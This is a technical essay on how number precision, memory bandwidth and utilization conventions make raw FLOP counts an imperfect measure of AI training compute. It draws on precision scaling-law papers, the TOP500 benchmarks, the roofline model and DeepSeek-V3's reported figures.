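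The ratio of FP8 to BF16 speed has also changed between generations of NVIDIA chips. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8, whereas Rubin's peak FP8 rate is 4.4 times its BF16 rate. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's TPUv4i peaks at 138 trillion operations per second in both BF16 and 8-bit integers, while NVIDIA's T4 peaks at 65 trillion in FP16 and 130 trillion in 8-bit integers.

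The peak rates therefore don't necessarily reflect how much circuitry the arithmetic needs. An 8-bit integer unit needs fewer gates than an FP8 one, but Rubin performs only 0.25 × 10¹⁵ integer operations per second, a seventieth of its FP8 rate. NVIDIA presumably expects customers to use the chip mainly for FP8 and NVFP4.

McLellan (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence...and Artificial Performance*, describes how the choice of number format can inflate a chip's advertised speed. If a 16-bit multiplier can split into eight 2-bit ones, the same hardware can be advertised as doing eight times as many operations per second. McLellan objects that one 16-bit operation is "not the same thing at all" as eight 2-bit ones.

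The capacity count depends on precision because it uses the peak rate directly. For a company that trains on 1,000 Rubin chips for ten days at 35% utilization, the count is 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16, 5.3 × 10²⁴ in FP8, and 1.06 × 10²⁵ in NVFP4, almost nine times the BF16 figure.

### Supercomputers with two scores

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by HPL, a benchmark that involves solving a large system of $n$ linear equations in FP64. The score is the standard operation count for this task, about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$, divided by the time taken.

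A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, also requires a solution with FP64 accuracy, but allows the machine to do most of the arithmetic in lower precision. The machine solves the system roughly in a narrow format, measures the remaining error in FP64, and uses the rough method again to correct it. The same method can solve $3x = 1$ using 0.3 as a rough reciprocal of 3. The first answer, $x = 0.3$, leaves an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so adding 0.3 × 0.1 gives 0.33. The next error is 0.01, and the next answer is 0.333.

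HPL-MxP credits the machine with the same $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations and doesn't count the corrections. These are the scores from the June 2025 lists, in 10¹⁸ FLOP/s:

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL scores varies from 4.5 to 11.5, so the two scores fail the constant-ratio test. The ranking also depends on the benchmark, since Frontier is 34% faster than Aurora on HPL but about 2% slower on HPL-MxP. Fugaku has the lowest ratio because its processors perform only four FP16 operations in the time of one FP64 operation, as expected from FP64 numbers having four times as many bits.

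The low-precision operations don't make the answer worse, since both benchmarks require the same accuracy. But HPL-MxP uses matrices that are easier to solve than HPL's, so the ratio of the two scores doesn't show how much faster a machine would be on an arbitrary problem. The benchmarks have separate lists, so supercomputer users at least know which precision each score refers to, whereas a single training FLOP count doesn't show this.

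### Do the exchange rates agree?

An exchange rate between precisions is the number of operations in the narrower format that use as many resources as one in the wider format. The table gives this rate for the two steps that matter most for AI training, FP32 to BF16 and BF16 to FP8.

| What the rate measures | FP32 to BF16 | BF16 to FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a multiplication, 7 nm | 6.2 | – |
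| Energy of a multiplication and an addition in the same format, 7 nm | 5.3 | – |
| The same, but with BF16 products added in FP32 | 2.9 | – |
| Energy of a whole floating-point unit, FPnew | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Area of a multiplier, inferred from Noh and colleagues | – | 2.9 |
| Peak rate, H100 | 15 | 2 |
| Peak rate, Rubin, matrix products | 10 | 4.4 |

An FP32 operation uses as much energy as 3 to 6 BF16 operations, but on NVIDIA's chips it takes as much time as 10 to 15, because NVIDIA gives far more of the chip to narrow formats than to FP32. The energy and time ratios between BF16 and FP8 are closer together, between 2 and 4.4, but the time ratio more than doubled from the H100 to Rubin.

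Weighting each operation by its number of bits, as some export rules do, gives an exchange rate of 2 both between FP32 and BF16 and between BF16 and FP8. For BF16 and FP8, this is about right for energy and for the H100's rates, but well below Rubin's rate. For FP32 and BF16, it is too low by every measure in the table.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one Rubin chip at its peak rate about 29,000 days in FP32, 2,900 in BF16, 660 in FP8 and 330 in NVFP4. The unweighted count is the same in all four formats. Within one format on one kind of chip, the count is proportional to the time at peak rate, so it is still useful for comparing two BF16 runs on the same hardware. No fixed set of weights for the formats would make the count proportional to both energy and time, and weights based on time would need revising with each new generation of chips.

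## What an operation contributes to training at different precisions

A scaling law depends on how much an operation lowers the loss, not on the energy or chip time it uses. The exchange rate for loss is the number of operations in a narrow format needed to lower the loss as much as one operation in BF16. If the rate for FP8 is 1, a run of 10²⁴ FP8 operations should produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ BF16 operations. If the rate is 2, the FP8 run should only match a run of 5 × 10²³ BF16 operations.

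The usual argument for a rate of 1 is based on loss curves. A developer trains the same model on the same tokens twice, once in each format. The plain count, which ignores format, is the same for both runs. If the loss curves coincide, the narrow operations contributed as much as the wide ones, and the count needs no correction.

Loss curves can look almost identical even when the runs used very different amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, doubling the compute lowers the loss above the irreducible floor by about 12%. If the floor makes up 90% of the total loss, the total falls by only 1.2%. A 1% gap between two curves could therefore correspond to nearly a factor of two in compute.

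### Precision as a discount on model size

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to measure the effect directly. They trained 465 language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law:

$$L = \frac{A}{[N f(P)]^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

A model with $N$ parameters trained in $P$ bits does as well as a full-precision model with $N f(P)$ parameters, where $f(P)$ is between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues call $N f(P)$ the effective parameter count.

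The discount $f(P)$ is the product of three factors, one each for the weights, the activations and the attention computation. Each factor has the form $1 - e^{-P/\gamma + n}$. The fitted values of $\gamma$ and $n$ are 2.67 and 0.30 for weights, 2.21 and 1.41 for activations, and 0.96 and 2.42 for attention. At 8 bits the factors are 0.932, 0.891 and 0.997, so $f$ is 0.83. At 4 bits they are 0.696, 0.331 and 0.828, so $f$ is 0.19.

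Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, for a plain count of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The table shows the loss the fitted law predicts at three precisions, and how large the model would have to be, with the same tokens, to match the 16-bit loss.

| Bits | $f(P)$ | Loss with one billion parameters | Parameters needed to match 16 bits | Plain count of the matching run | Count weighted by $P/16$ |
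|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 3.050 | 1.0 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 0.83 | 3.064 | 1.2 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 0.19 | 3.236 | 5.2 billion | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The 8-bit loss is only 0.5% higher than the 16-bit loss, but the developer needs 20% more operations to close the gap. By operation count alone, 16-bit training is the most efficient. The last column uses the formula of Kumar and colleagues, $C = \frac{6}{16}NDP$, which weights each operation in proportion to its bits. By that measure, the 8-bit run uses 40% less compute than the 16-bit run, and the 4-bit run uses 30% more.

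Under this law, precision only multiplies $N$, so 1.2 operations in 8 bits replace one in 16 bits at any scale, and researchers could correct the plain count with one fixed weight per format. The best precision doesn't depend on the compute budget either, provided the developer can choose model size, tokens and precision together. For a given budget $C$, the product of effective parameters and tokens is proportional to $f(P)/P$, which is largest at about 7 bits with the constants above. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. If the developer fixes the model size in advance, the best precision rises slowly with the budget.

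The cost formula is less certain than the discount, because chip time isn't proportional to the number of bits. At Rubin's peak rates, where FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, the 8-bit run in the table would take 27% as long as the 16-bit run, rather than the 60% the formula gives.

One weakness of the discount is that Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, using simulated integer formats, and left the backward pass in high precision. Their cost formula still counts both passes at $P$ bits, so it includes the savings from a low-precision backward pass but not any harm to training. They did check the results with floating-point models of up to about 1.6 billion parameters. The best precision was again near 7 to 8 bits, and the loss was slightly lower than the law predicted, most clearly at 4 bits.

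The discount also depends on how the software rounds, so two runs with the same operation count and number of bits can get different amounts of training from their operations. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) rounded only the weights of models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They compared evenly spaced values with values that a clustering algorithm placed where the weights were most common. The fitted $\gamma$ was 3.71 for even spacing and 3.32 for clustering, which gives discounts of 0.68 and 0.72 at 4.25 bits per weight. Other constants in the two fits differ too, but clustering gave the lower loss throughout.

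What an operation contributes can also change after training, because developers often train in BF16 and then round the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter, so beyond some point extra training adds to the operation count but makes the rounded model worse. The effect became significant at around 5 bits, for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

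### Large models in 4 bits

The fit by Kumar and colleagues implies that the computation saved by 4-bit training doesn't make up for the loss of model quality, but they tested a simple kind of rounding on small models. NVIDIA has since trained larger models in NVFP4 with methods designed to limit the loss of quality.

One such method is stochastic rounding. NVFP4 can represent 1 and 1.5 but not 1.2. Ordinary rounding turns every 1.2 into 1, which is always too low. Stochastic rounding gives 1.5 40% of the time and 1 the other 60%, so the average is correct. Another method, the random Hadamard transform, mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads an unusually large value over its neighbours. Without it, one outlier can make the small values in its block round to zero.

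NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8 (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*). The 6ND rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for both runs. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of training, then the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% while NVIDIA lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of the run. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was slightly better on average at mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse at coding (56.7% against 59.5%), a difference that NVIDIA suspects is noise.

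These scores support a rate close to 1 between NVFP4 and FP8. They are weaker evidence about BF16, because the comparison doesn't measure any drop in scores from using FP8 instead of BF16. NVIDIA also kept some linear layers in BF16. When it put every linear layer in NVFP4, training diverged, meaning that the training loss stopped falling and became unstable.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit runs with BF16 directly in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* They combined the best parts of several earlier recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, with the last 15% of layers in BF16. The final training loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% above for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. Repeated runs of an earlier recipe differed by only 0.03 to 0.06%,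 so variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps.

We can use the refit Chinchilla exponent of −0.178 to estimate how much compute it would take to close these gaps. If the floor is 80% of the loss, a 1.2% gap is 6% of the part above the floor, and closing it takes $1.06^{1/0.178} \approx 1.39$ times the operations. The table gives the same estimate for all three models.

| NVFP4 model | Compared with | Loss gap | Extra operations if the floor is 80% of the loss | If it is 90% |
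|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | FP8 | 1.5% | 50% | 120% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | 1.2% | 40% | 90% |
| 30 billion (3.2 billion active), 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | 0.81% | 25% | 55% |

These estimates are rough because they assume that a developer would scale model size and tokens together, and that extra training can make up for the error. But they show why a gap of only 1% doesn't establish a rate of 1. In the two runs compared with BF16, the operations contributed an estimated 53% to 80% as much as BF16 operations would have. Weighting the operations by their bits, with 15% of the layers in BF16, would reduce each run's count to 36% of the plain count. The plain count therefore overstates what the 4-bit operations contributed, and the bit-weighted count understates it.

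The rate also changes over time as training recipes improve. Agrusa and colleagues' recipe reduced the gap by 0.24 percentage points for the dense model and 0.36 for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. An NVFP4 operation now contributes more than it did a year earlier, although the format and the count have not changed. Further improvements could bring the rate closer to 1.

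Even with better recipes, some layers still need high precision. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the improved recipe and every layer in NVFP4, diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Purely 4-bit training didn't replace the BF16 run for that model, so the exchange rate between 4-bit and BF16 operations isn't defined.

The length of training also matters. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. When they kept all layers of the mixture-of-experts model in 4 bits, the gap to BF16 grew throughout training for every recipe. A short test on a small model could therefore give a rate near 1 for a method that does much worse in a long run.

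### Errors that more training does not remove

Kumar and colleagues' scaling law treats rounding as equivalent to shrinking the model, so a developer can always compensate by adding parameters. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that some of the error from rounding remains however large the run.

They give an example with a single weight. The loss is $(\theta - \frac{1}{4})^2$, so the best weight is 0.25. But the forward pass rounds the weight to a whole number, and the best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training keeps an unrounded copy of the weight and updates it with gradients computed at the rounded value. When the unrounded copy is at 0.5, it rounds to 1, and the gradient pushes it down. It then rounds to 0, where the gradient is a third as large and pushes it up, so three more steps return it to 0.5.

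The rounded weight therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. Its average loss is 3/16, three times the loss of the best rounded weight. Smaller steps don't lower this loss, because the cycle has the same proportions at any step size. More data doesn't lower it either.

Kim and colleagues add this persistent error to the scaling law:

$$L = \left[\frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}\right]^{\gamma} + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b + E$$

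The factor $\rho_N$ discounts the model size according to the precision of the forward pass, and $\rho_D$ discounts the tokens according to the precision of the backward pass. $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_b$ are the persistent errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes. If a BF16 run reaches a loss below $E + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b$, no low-precision run can match it. As the budget grows toward that point, the exchange rate rises without limit.

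They tested the law on 375 runs of models with 280 to 910 million parameters. It predicted the loss of larger or longer runs better than an earlier law that has no terms for persistent errors. Its mean squared error was 1.6 to 11 times smaller across their own runs and a published set of runs. Most of the improvement came from the forward term, $\epsilon_f$. Leaving it out tripled the error, while leaving out the backward term, $\epsilon_b$, raised the error by 9%, so the evidence for a persistent error from the backward pass is much weaker.

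This fits their measurements of how rounding affects the loss. For a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.72%, depending on the method, and using it only in the forward pass raised it by 0.94 to 1.22%. The backward pass had the smaller effect even though it contains two thirds of the operations in the 6ND rule. So even within one run in one format, operations don't all have the same effect on the loss.

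Kim and colleagues also count compute in "BF16-equivalent" FLOP, dividing the operations in each format by that format's speedup over BF16. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and an 8-bit format is 1.8 times as fast, the best choice for the forward pass changes from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ BF16-equivalent FLOP, and the change is complete for the backward pass at about 5 × 10²². NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run used more compute than either threshold, so by this law it should have used 8 bits for both passes. But 5 × 10²² is about 250 times the compute of the largest run in the study, and the prediction assumes that small persistent errors stay the same over that whole range.

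Researchers at Tencent and several universities reached a different law in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025). They trained 366 models, found that the law of Kumar and colleagues fitted low-bit floating-point formats poorly, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law that grows with data and shrinks with model size:

$$L = \frac{n}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{d}{D^{\beta}} + E + k\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

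The constant $k$ is larger for formats with fewer exponent or mantissa bits. Because $D$ lowers one term and raises another, there is a critical amount of data beyond which additional training operations make the model worse. For a model with one billion parameters, the researchers estimate this amount at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in a 4-bit format.

NVIDIA's results cast doubt on the 4-bit estimate. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the critical amount grows as the square root of model size, so a 12-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 1.4 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained a model of that size on seven times as many tokens, and the NVFP4 loss still closely followed the FP8 loss. The Tencent researchers simulated their formats and didn't use NVIDIA's methods, though they rounded fewer of the inputs than real 4-bit hardware requires.

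Developers can reduce the penalty by training larger models on less data, but a low-precision operation still isn't worth a fixed fraction of a high-precision one. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = s$. Without the penalty, the best loss above the floor falls as $C^{-s/2}$, with model size and data both growing as $C^{1/2}$. With the penalty, at very large budgets it is best to grow the model as $C^{2/3}$ and the data as $C^{1/3}$, and the loss falls only as $C^{-s/3}$. Matching a high-precision run of $C$ operations would therefore take a number of low-precision operations proportional to $C^{3/2}$. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the best precision rises with the budget, though it stays between 4 and 8 bits from 10²¹ to 10³¹ FLOP.

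These laws may disagree partly because of the type of number. Integer formats have evenly spaced values, so the typical error is the same for large and small numbers. In floating-point formats, the error is roughly proportional to the number. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyzed both types in a linear model in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. Integer-like errors reduced the effective model size, as Kumar and colleagues found, because a fixed error can swamp the weakest features. Floating-point-like errors left the effective model size unchanged, which agrees with the Tencent law. Both types reduced the effective amount of data, and both added an error that more parameters or data didn't remove, unlike the law of Kumar and colleagues.

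### Rounding in the forward and backward passes

Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, proved how the loss falls with compute in a model simple enough to analyze exactly. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns each input into $M$ features. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the features into a prediction. The forward pass uses the features to make the prediction, and the backward pass multiplies them by the prediction error to get the gradient. Wang and Mahoney stochastically rounded the features separately in each pass.

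For each budget, they chose the width $M$ and training length that gave the lowest error above the floor. Their formula for compute weights each operation by its number of bits, but at a fixed precision this only multiplies the count by a constant. The results depend on $a$ and $b$, which describe how quickly the inputs and the pattern to be learned become weaker from one direction to the next. The table gives the exponent for each case, and its value when $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$.

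| What the computer rounds | Error falls as budget to the power | With $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$ | Exchange rate after a 1,000-fold increase in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $-(b-1)/(a+1)$ | −1/6 | – |
| Forward features | $-(b-1)/(a+1)$ | −1/6 | Stays within fixed limits |
| Backward features | $-(b-1)/(a+b)$ | −1/7 | 3.2 times higher |
| Both | $-(b-1)/(2a)$ | −1/8 | 10 times higher |

The last column follows from the exponents. An exact run with budget $F$ reaches an error proportional to $F^{-1/6}$. A run with rounding in both passes needs a budget proportional to $F^{8/6}$ to reach the same error, so the exchange rate grows as $F^{1/3}$. The right weight for the format depends on the size of the run, so no fixed weight could correct the count.

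Rounding affects the training update differently in the two passes. Rounding the forward features changes the prediction slightly, so the update moves the weights along the exact features by a slightly wrong amount. This acts like extra noise in the training labels. Rounding the backward features moves the weights in directions that have little to do with the data. In directions where the data vary little, later training examples hardly correct the error.

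These results apply to a model whose weights are averaged over all of training. For the weights at the final step, Wang and Mahoney found that forward rounding does more harm than backward rounding when the model is wide enough, which is consistent with results from the language models that Kim and colleagues trained.

There are good reasons not to apply the exponents to real training runs. The model in the theory is linear, its first layer never learns, and it uses fresh data at every step. The theory also assumes separate copies of each activation for the forward and backward passes, but standard training software often uses one rounded copy for both. When Wang and Mahoney trained a small transformer with one-bit mantissas, sharing the copy gave a lower loss than rounding twice. Even in their simulations of the linear model, the error fell faster than the predicted −1/8 power when both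 passes were rounded. They attribute this to settings outside the theorem's conditions.

Low precision can still be a good choice at a given budget even if the exchange rate grows. In one simulation with a fixed budget, one-bit rounding in both passes allowed a wider model and longer training, and the error was 9.7% lower than with exact arithmetic. The exponents describe what happens as budgets grow, and an operation that contributes less can still be worth using if it uses little enough of the budget.

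Under the theory, adding bits as the model grows keeps the rate nearly constant. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, the backward pass needs one more mantissa bit for every 16-fold increase in width, and the two passes together need one more for every fourfold increase. The error then falls as fast as with exact arithmetic, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Developers have instead moved to narrower formats as budgets have grown. If each operation in the newest formats contributes less, the plain count overstates the effective compute of the largest recent runs relative to older ones. Even if the contribution per operation halved over a 10,000-fold increase in the plain count, correcting for it would change the exponent for the best model size only from 0.5 to about 0.54. The evidence so far can't show whether such a halving occurs, because no one has published a comparison of the same large model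 trained in BF16 and NVFP4 at several widely spaced budgets.

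## Memory bandwidth and utilization

A chip can multiply two numbers only after they arrive from memory, and its arithmetic circuits are often idle until then. Two computations with the same operation count and number format can therefore take very different amounts of time on the same chip.

An AI chip has a small, fast on-chip memory next to its arithmetic circuits. It also has a much larger and slower main memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's weights. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to or from main memory.

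### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates whether arithmetic or memory limits the speed of a computation. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, borrowed it from scientific computing to analyze Google's first AI chip. The model needs the chip's peak rate, its memory bandwidth and the computation's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per byte moved to or from main memory:

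$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(\text{peak rate},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak rate, then stays flat.

NVIDIA's H100 peaks at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16 and has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. A computation must therefore do about 295 operations per byte transferred to reach that peak. The table applies the model to three computations in BF16, where each number takes two bytes. The last two use a language model with 8 billion parameters and ignore attention.

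| Computation | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Attainable share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1,365 | 100% |
| Generating one token | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0.3% |
| Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 100% |

For the matrix product, the chip reads two matrices and writes a third. At peak rates, the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds and the data transfer 0.03, so arithmetic limits the speed. The matrices don't all fit in on-chip memory, so the chip reads some parts more than once, but the intensity is over four times what the chip needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Narrower matrices have lower intensity, because the operations grow as the cube of the width and the data only as the square. Below a width of about 900, memory limits the speed.

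To generate a token, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes of weights and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. When the chip processes a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each weight for all the tokens, so the whole prompt takes about 16 milliseconds. Generating 1,000 tokens one by one takes the same number of operations but 4.8 seconds, about 300 times as long. Companies narrow this gap by generating text for many users at once.

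*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of a recurrent language-model architecture, uses the same reasoning. It estimates inference time by dividing operations by an effective arithmetic rate if arithmetic is expected to take longer than moving data, or bytes by an effective bandwidth otherwise, and then adds a constant overhead.

Pretraining is more like reading prompts than generating text, because each weight is used for thousands of tokens per batch. Reinforcement learning involves both generating text and training on it. By the count given earlier, generating a token takes $2N$ operations and training on it takes $6N$, so generation should need a third as much arithmetic. But in Beam's reinforcement learning campaign, Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 times as many chips for generation as for training. Low arithmetic intensity probably explains much of this, but not all, because Beam also paused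 during generation to run tools.

Memory also limits what developers gain from narrower formats. An FP8 number takes half the bytes of a BF16 number, so switching to FP8 doubles the operations per byte. The switch raises Rubin's peak rate 4.4-fold, but a computation limited by memory speeds up at most twofold.

### The energy of moving data

Moving a number from main memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. In the 7-nanometre figures from Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, reading 64 bits from HBM takes 250 to 450 picojoules, or about 63 to 113 picojoules per BF16 number. A BF16 multiplication followed by an FP32 addition takes 0.59 picojoules, so fetching one input takes 100 to 190 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

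How much main memory adds to the total energy depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves. In the large matrix product above, the intensity is 1,365, so main memory adds only 8 to 14% to the energy of the arithmetic. When the chip generates text for a single user, main memory uses 100 to 190 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Jouppi and colleagues write that reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic. They therefore designed Google's first AI chip, the TPU, to pass each number directly from one multiplier to the next instead of reading it from memory again for each use.

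An operation count is a reasonable guide to energy only for computations that do many operations per byte of data moved. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When data transfer limits speed, the chip's activity counter can stay high while the chip achieves a smaller share of its peak arithmetic rate.

### Equal counts with unequal times

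The first TPU, which Google deployed in its data centres in 2015, is an early example of memory limiting AI workloads. It could perform 92 × 10¹² operations per second on 8-bit integers, but its main memory supplied only 34 × 10⁹ bytes per second. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that an application needed about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte of weights to reach that speed. They analyzed six applications that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference.

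| Application | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | Attainable share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 0 | 200 | 15% |
| Fully connected network 1 | 168 | 12% |
| Recurrent network 0 | 64 | 5% |
| Recurrent network 1 | 96 | 7% |
| Convolutional network 0 | 2,888 | 100% |
| Convolutional network 1 | 1,750 | 100% |

Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications, and those four accounted for about 90% of the TPUs in use. By the roofline model, a trillion operations in the first recurrent network would take about 21 times as long as a trillion in either convolutional network. According to the paper, giving the TPU the faster memory of a contemporary graphics card would have tripled the rate it achieved. Every application's operation count would have stayed the same.

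ShuffleNet V2, a 2018 image-recognition network for phones, has layer widths chosen partly to limit memory traffic. The simplest layers in such networks combine a set of input numbers into a set of output numbers at each position in an image. With 56 × 56 positions, a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs per position takes 51 million multiply-accumulates, the same as a layer with 32 inputs and 512 outputs. But the first layer reads and writes about 0.8 million numbers and the second 1.7 million. For a given operation count, such layers move the least data when they have equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

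The time attention takes can depend on the software, even when the model is the same. For each attention head, a simple implementation writes a score for each pair of tokens to main memory, reads the scores back to convert them into proportions, writes the proportions, and reads them again. In BF16 this moves 8 bytes per pair. A head with 128 numbers per token performs 512 operations per pair, or 64 per byte moved, so memory bandwidth would limit an H100 to at most 22% of its peak speed.

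FlashAttention, a widely used program from 2022, avoids storing the table. *AVO* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to optimize software, explains that the program processes the keys in blocks, keeps a running maximum and sum for each query, and updates the output after every block. If it read the queries, keys and values only once, it would perform about 4,096 operations per byte on a sequence of 8,192 tokens, far above the H100's threshold. It rereads some data, but arithmetic usually limits its speed.

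FlashAttention runs faster than standard attention even though it recalculates the scores in the backward pass, which raises the executed operation count for attention by about a sixth.

Converting attention scores into proportions takes about five operations per pair of tokens, or 1% of what the matrix products take, and most operation counts leave it out. But according to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), this step limits how fast attention runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as the matrix products get faster.

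Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, measured convolutional layers on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. When they made the filters wider and the images smaller to keep the operation count the same, the running time rose roughly with the square of the filter width. For layers with 150 channels, the time then dropped suddenly from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filter width exceeded 19. These layers then ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many operations. In another experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20% faster than the others.

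The two researchers were replicating an earlier study that proposed a formula for converting operation counts into running times. On the newer chip, the formula mostly underestimated the times. The original authors had published no measurement code, so the underestimates may be partly due to differences in set-up. The tests used single layers on a consumer graphics card, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to language-model training. The results do suggest that a correction fitted to one chip can fail on a newer one.

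### What utilization is measured against

For a language model, the usual formula for utilization is:

$$\text{utilization} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{peak rate}}$$

Developers call this model FLOP utilization (MFU) because the operations per token are calculated from a formula for the model and exclude recomputation. Each of the three quantities depends on choices that affect the result.

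A chip's peak rate depends on the number format. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* uses the peak for each run's format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) instead divides by the BF16 peak even for 8-bit runs, so that all its runs can be compared on one scale, and notes that the results are not utilization of the FP8 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses the BF16 peak for 4-bit runs, so a run could exceed 100% without the chip exceeding any of its limits.

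The time period used also affects the result. For Google's TPUs, the benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides the operations by the time the chips spent on steps that contain arithmetic, so time spent waiting between those steps doesn't lower the result.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail about its DeepSeek-V3 model to calculate utilization in several ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so the 6ND rule gives:

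$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) = 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 432 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip as 43.73% of the BF16 peak, which implies a peak of about 988 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the same as the H100's. At that rate, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported chip-hours, so utilization was 33%.

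However, DeepSeek ran much of the arithmetic in FP8, for which the peak is twice as high. Against the FP8 peak, the run's utilization was 17%. Neither figure is exactly right, because the run mixed FP8 with wider formats.

The total also includes 124,000 hours for extending the context window and post-training, which used other tokens. Counting only the 2.664 million pretraining hours raises the BF16 figure to 35%.

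DeepSeek reports a utilization of 43.73%, or 432 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is higher than the 35% from the 6ND rule because it includes attention. DeepSeek also reports 38.94%, or 385 × 10¹² FLOP/s, when it leaves out the masked half of the attention matrix. The difference of 47 × 10¹² FLOP/s is half the attention work, so all of it must be about 94 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Without attention, the total is 338 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 34% of the peak, which agrees with the 6ND rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a utilization above 40% for training, which DeepSeek-V3 reaches only if we count the masked half.

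The reported chip-hours seem to include little or no lost time. DeepSeek measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported figure. DeepSeek describes the run as very stable, but it may have calculated the reported hours from the speed instead of recording them.

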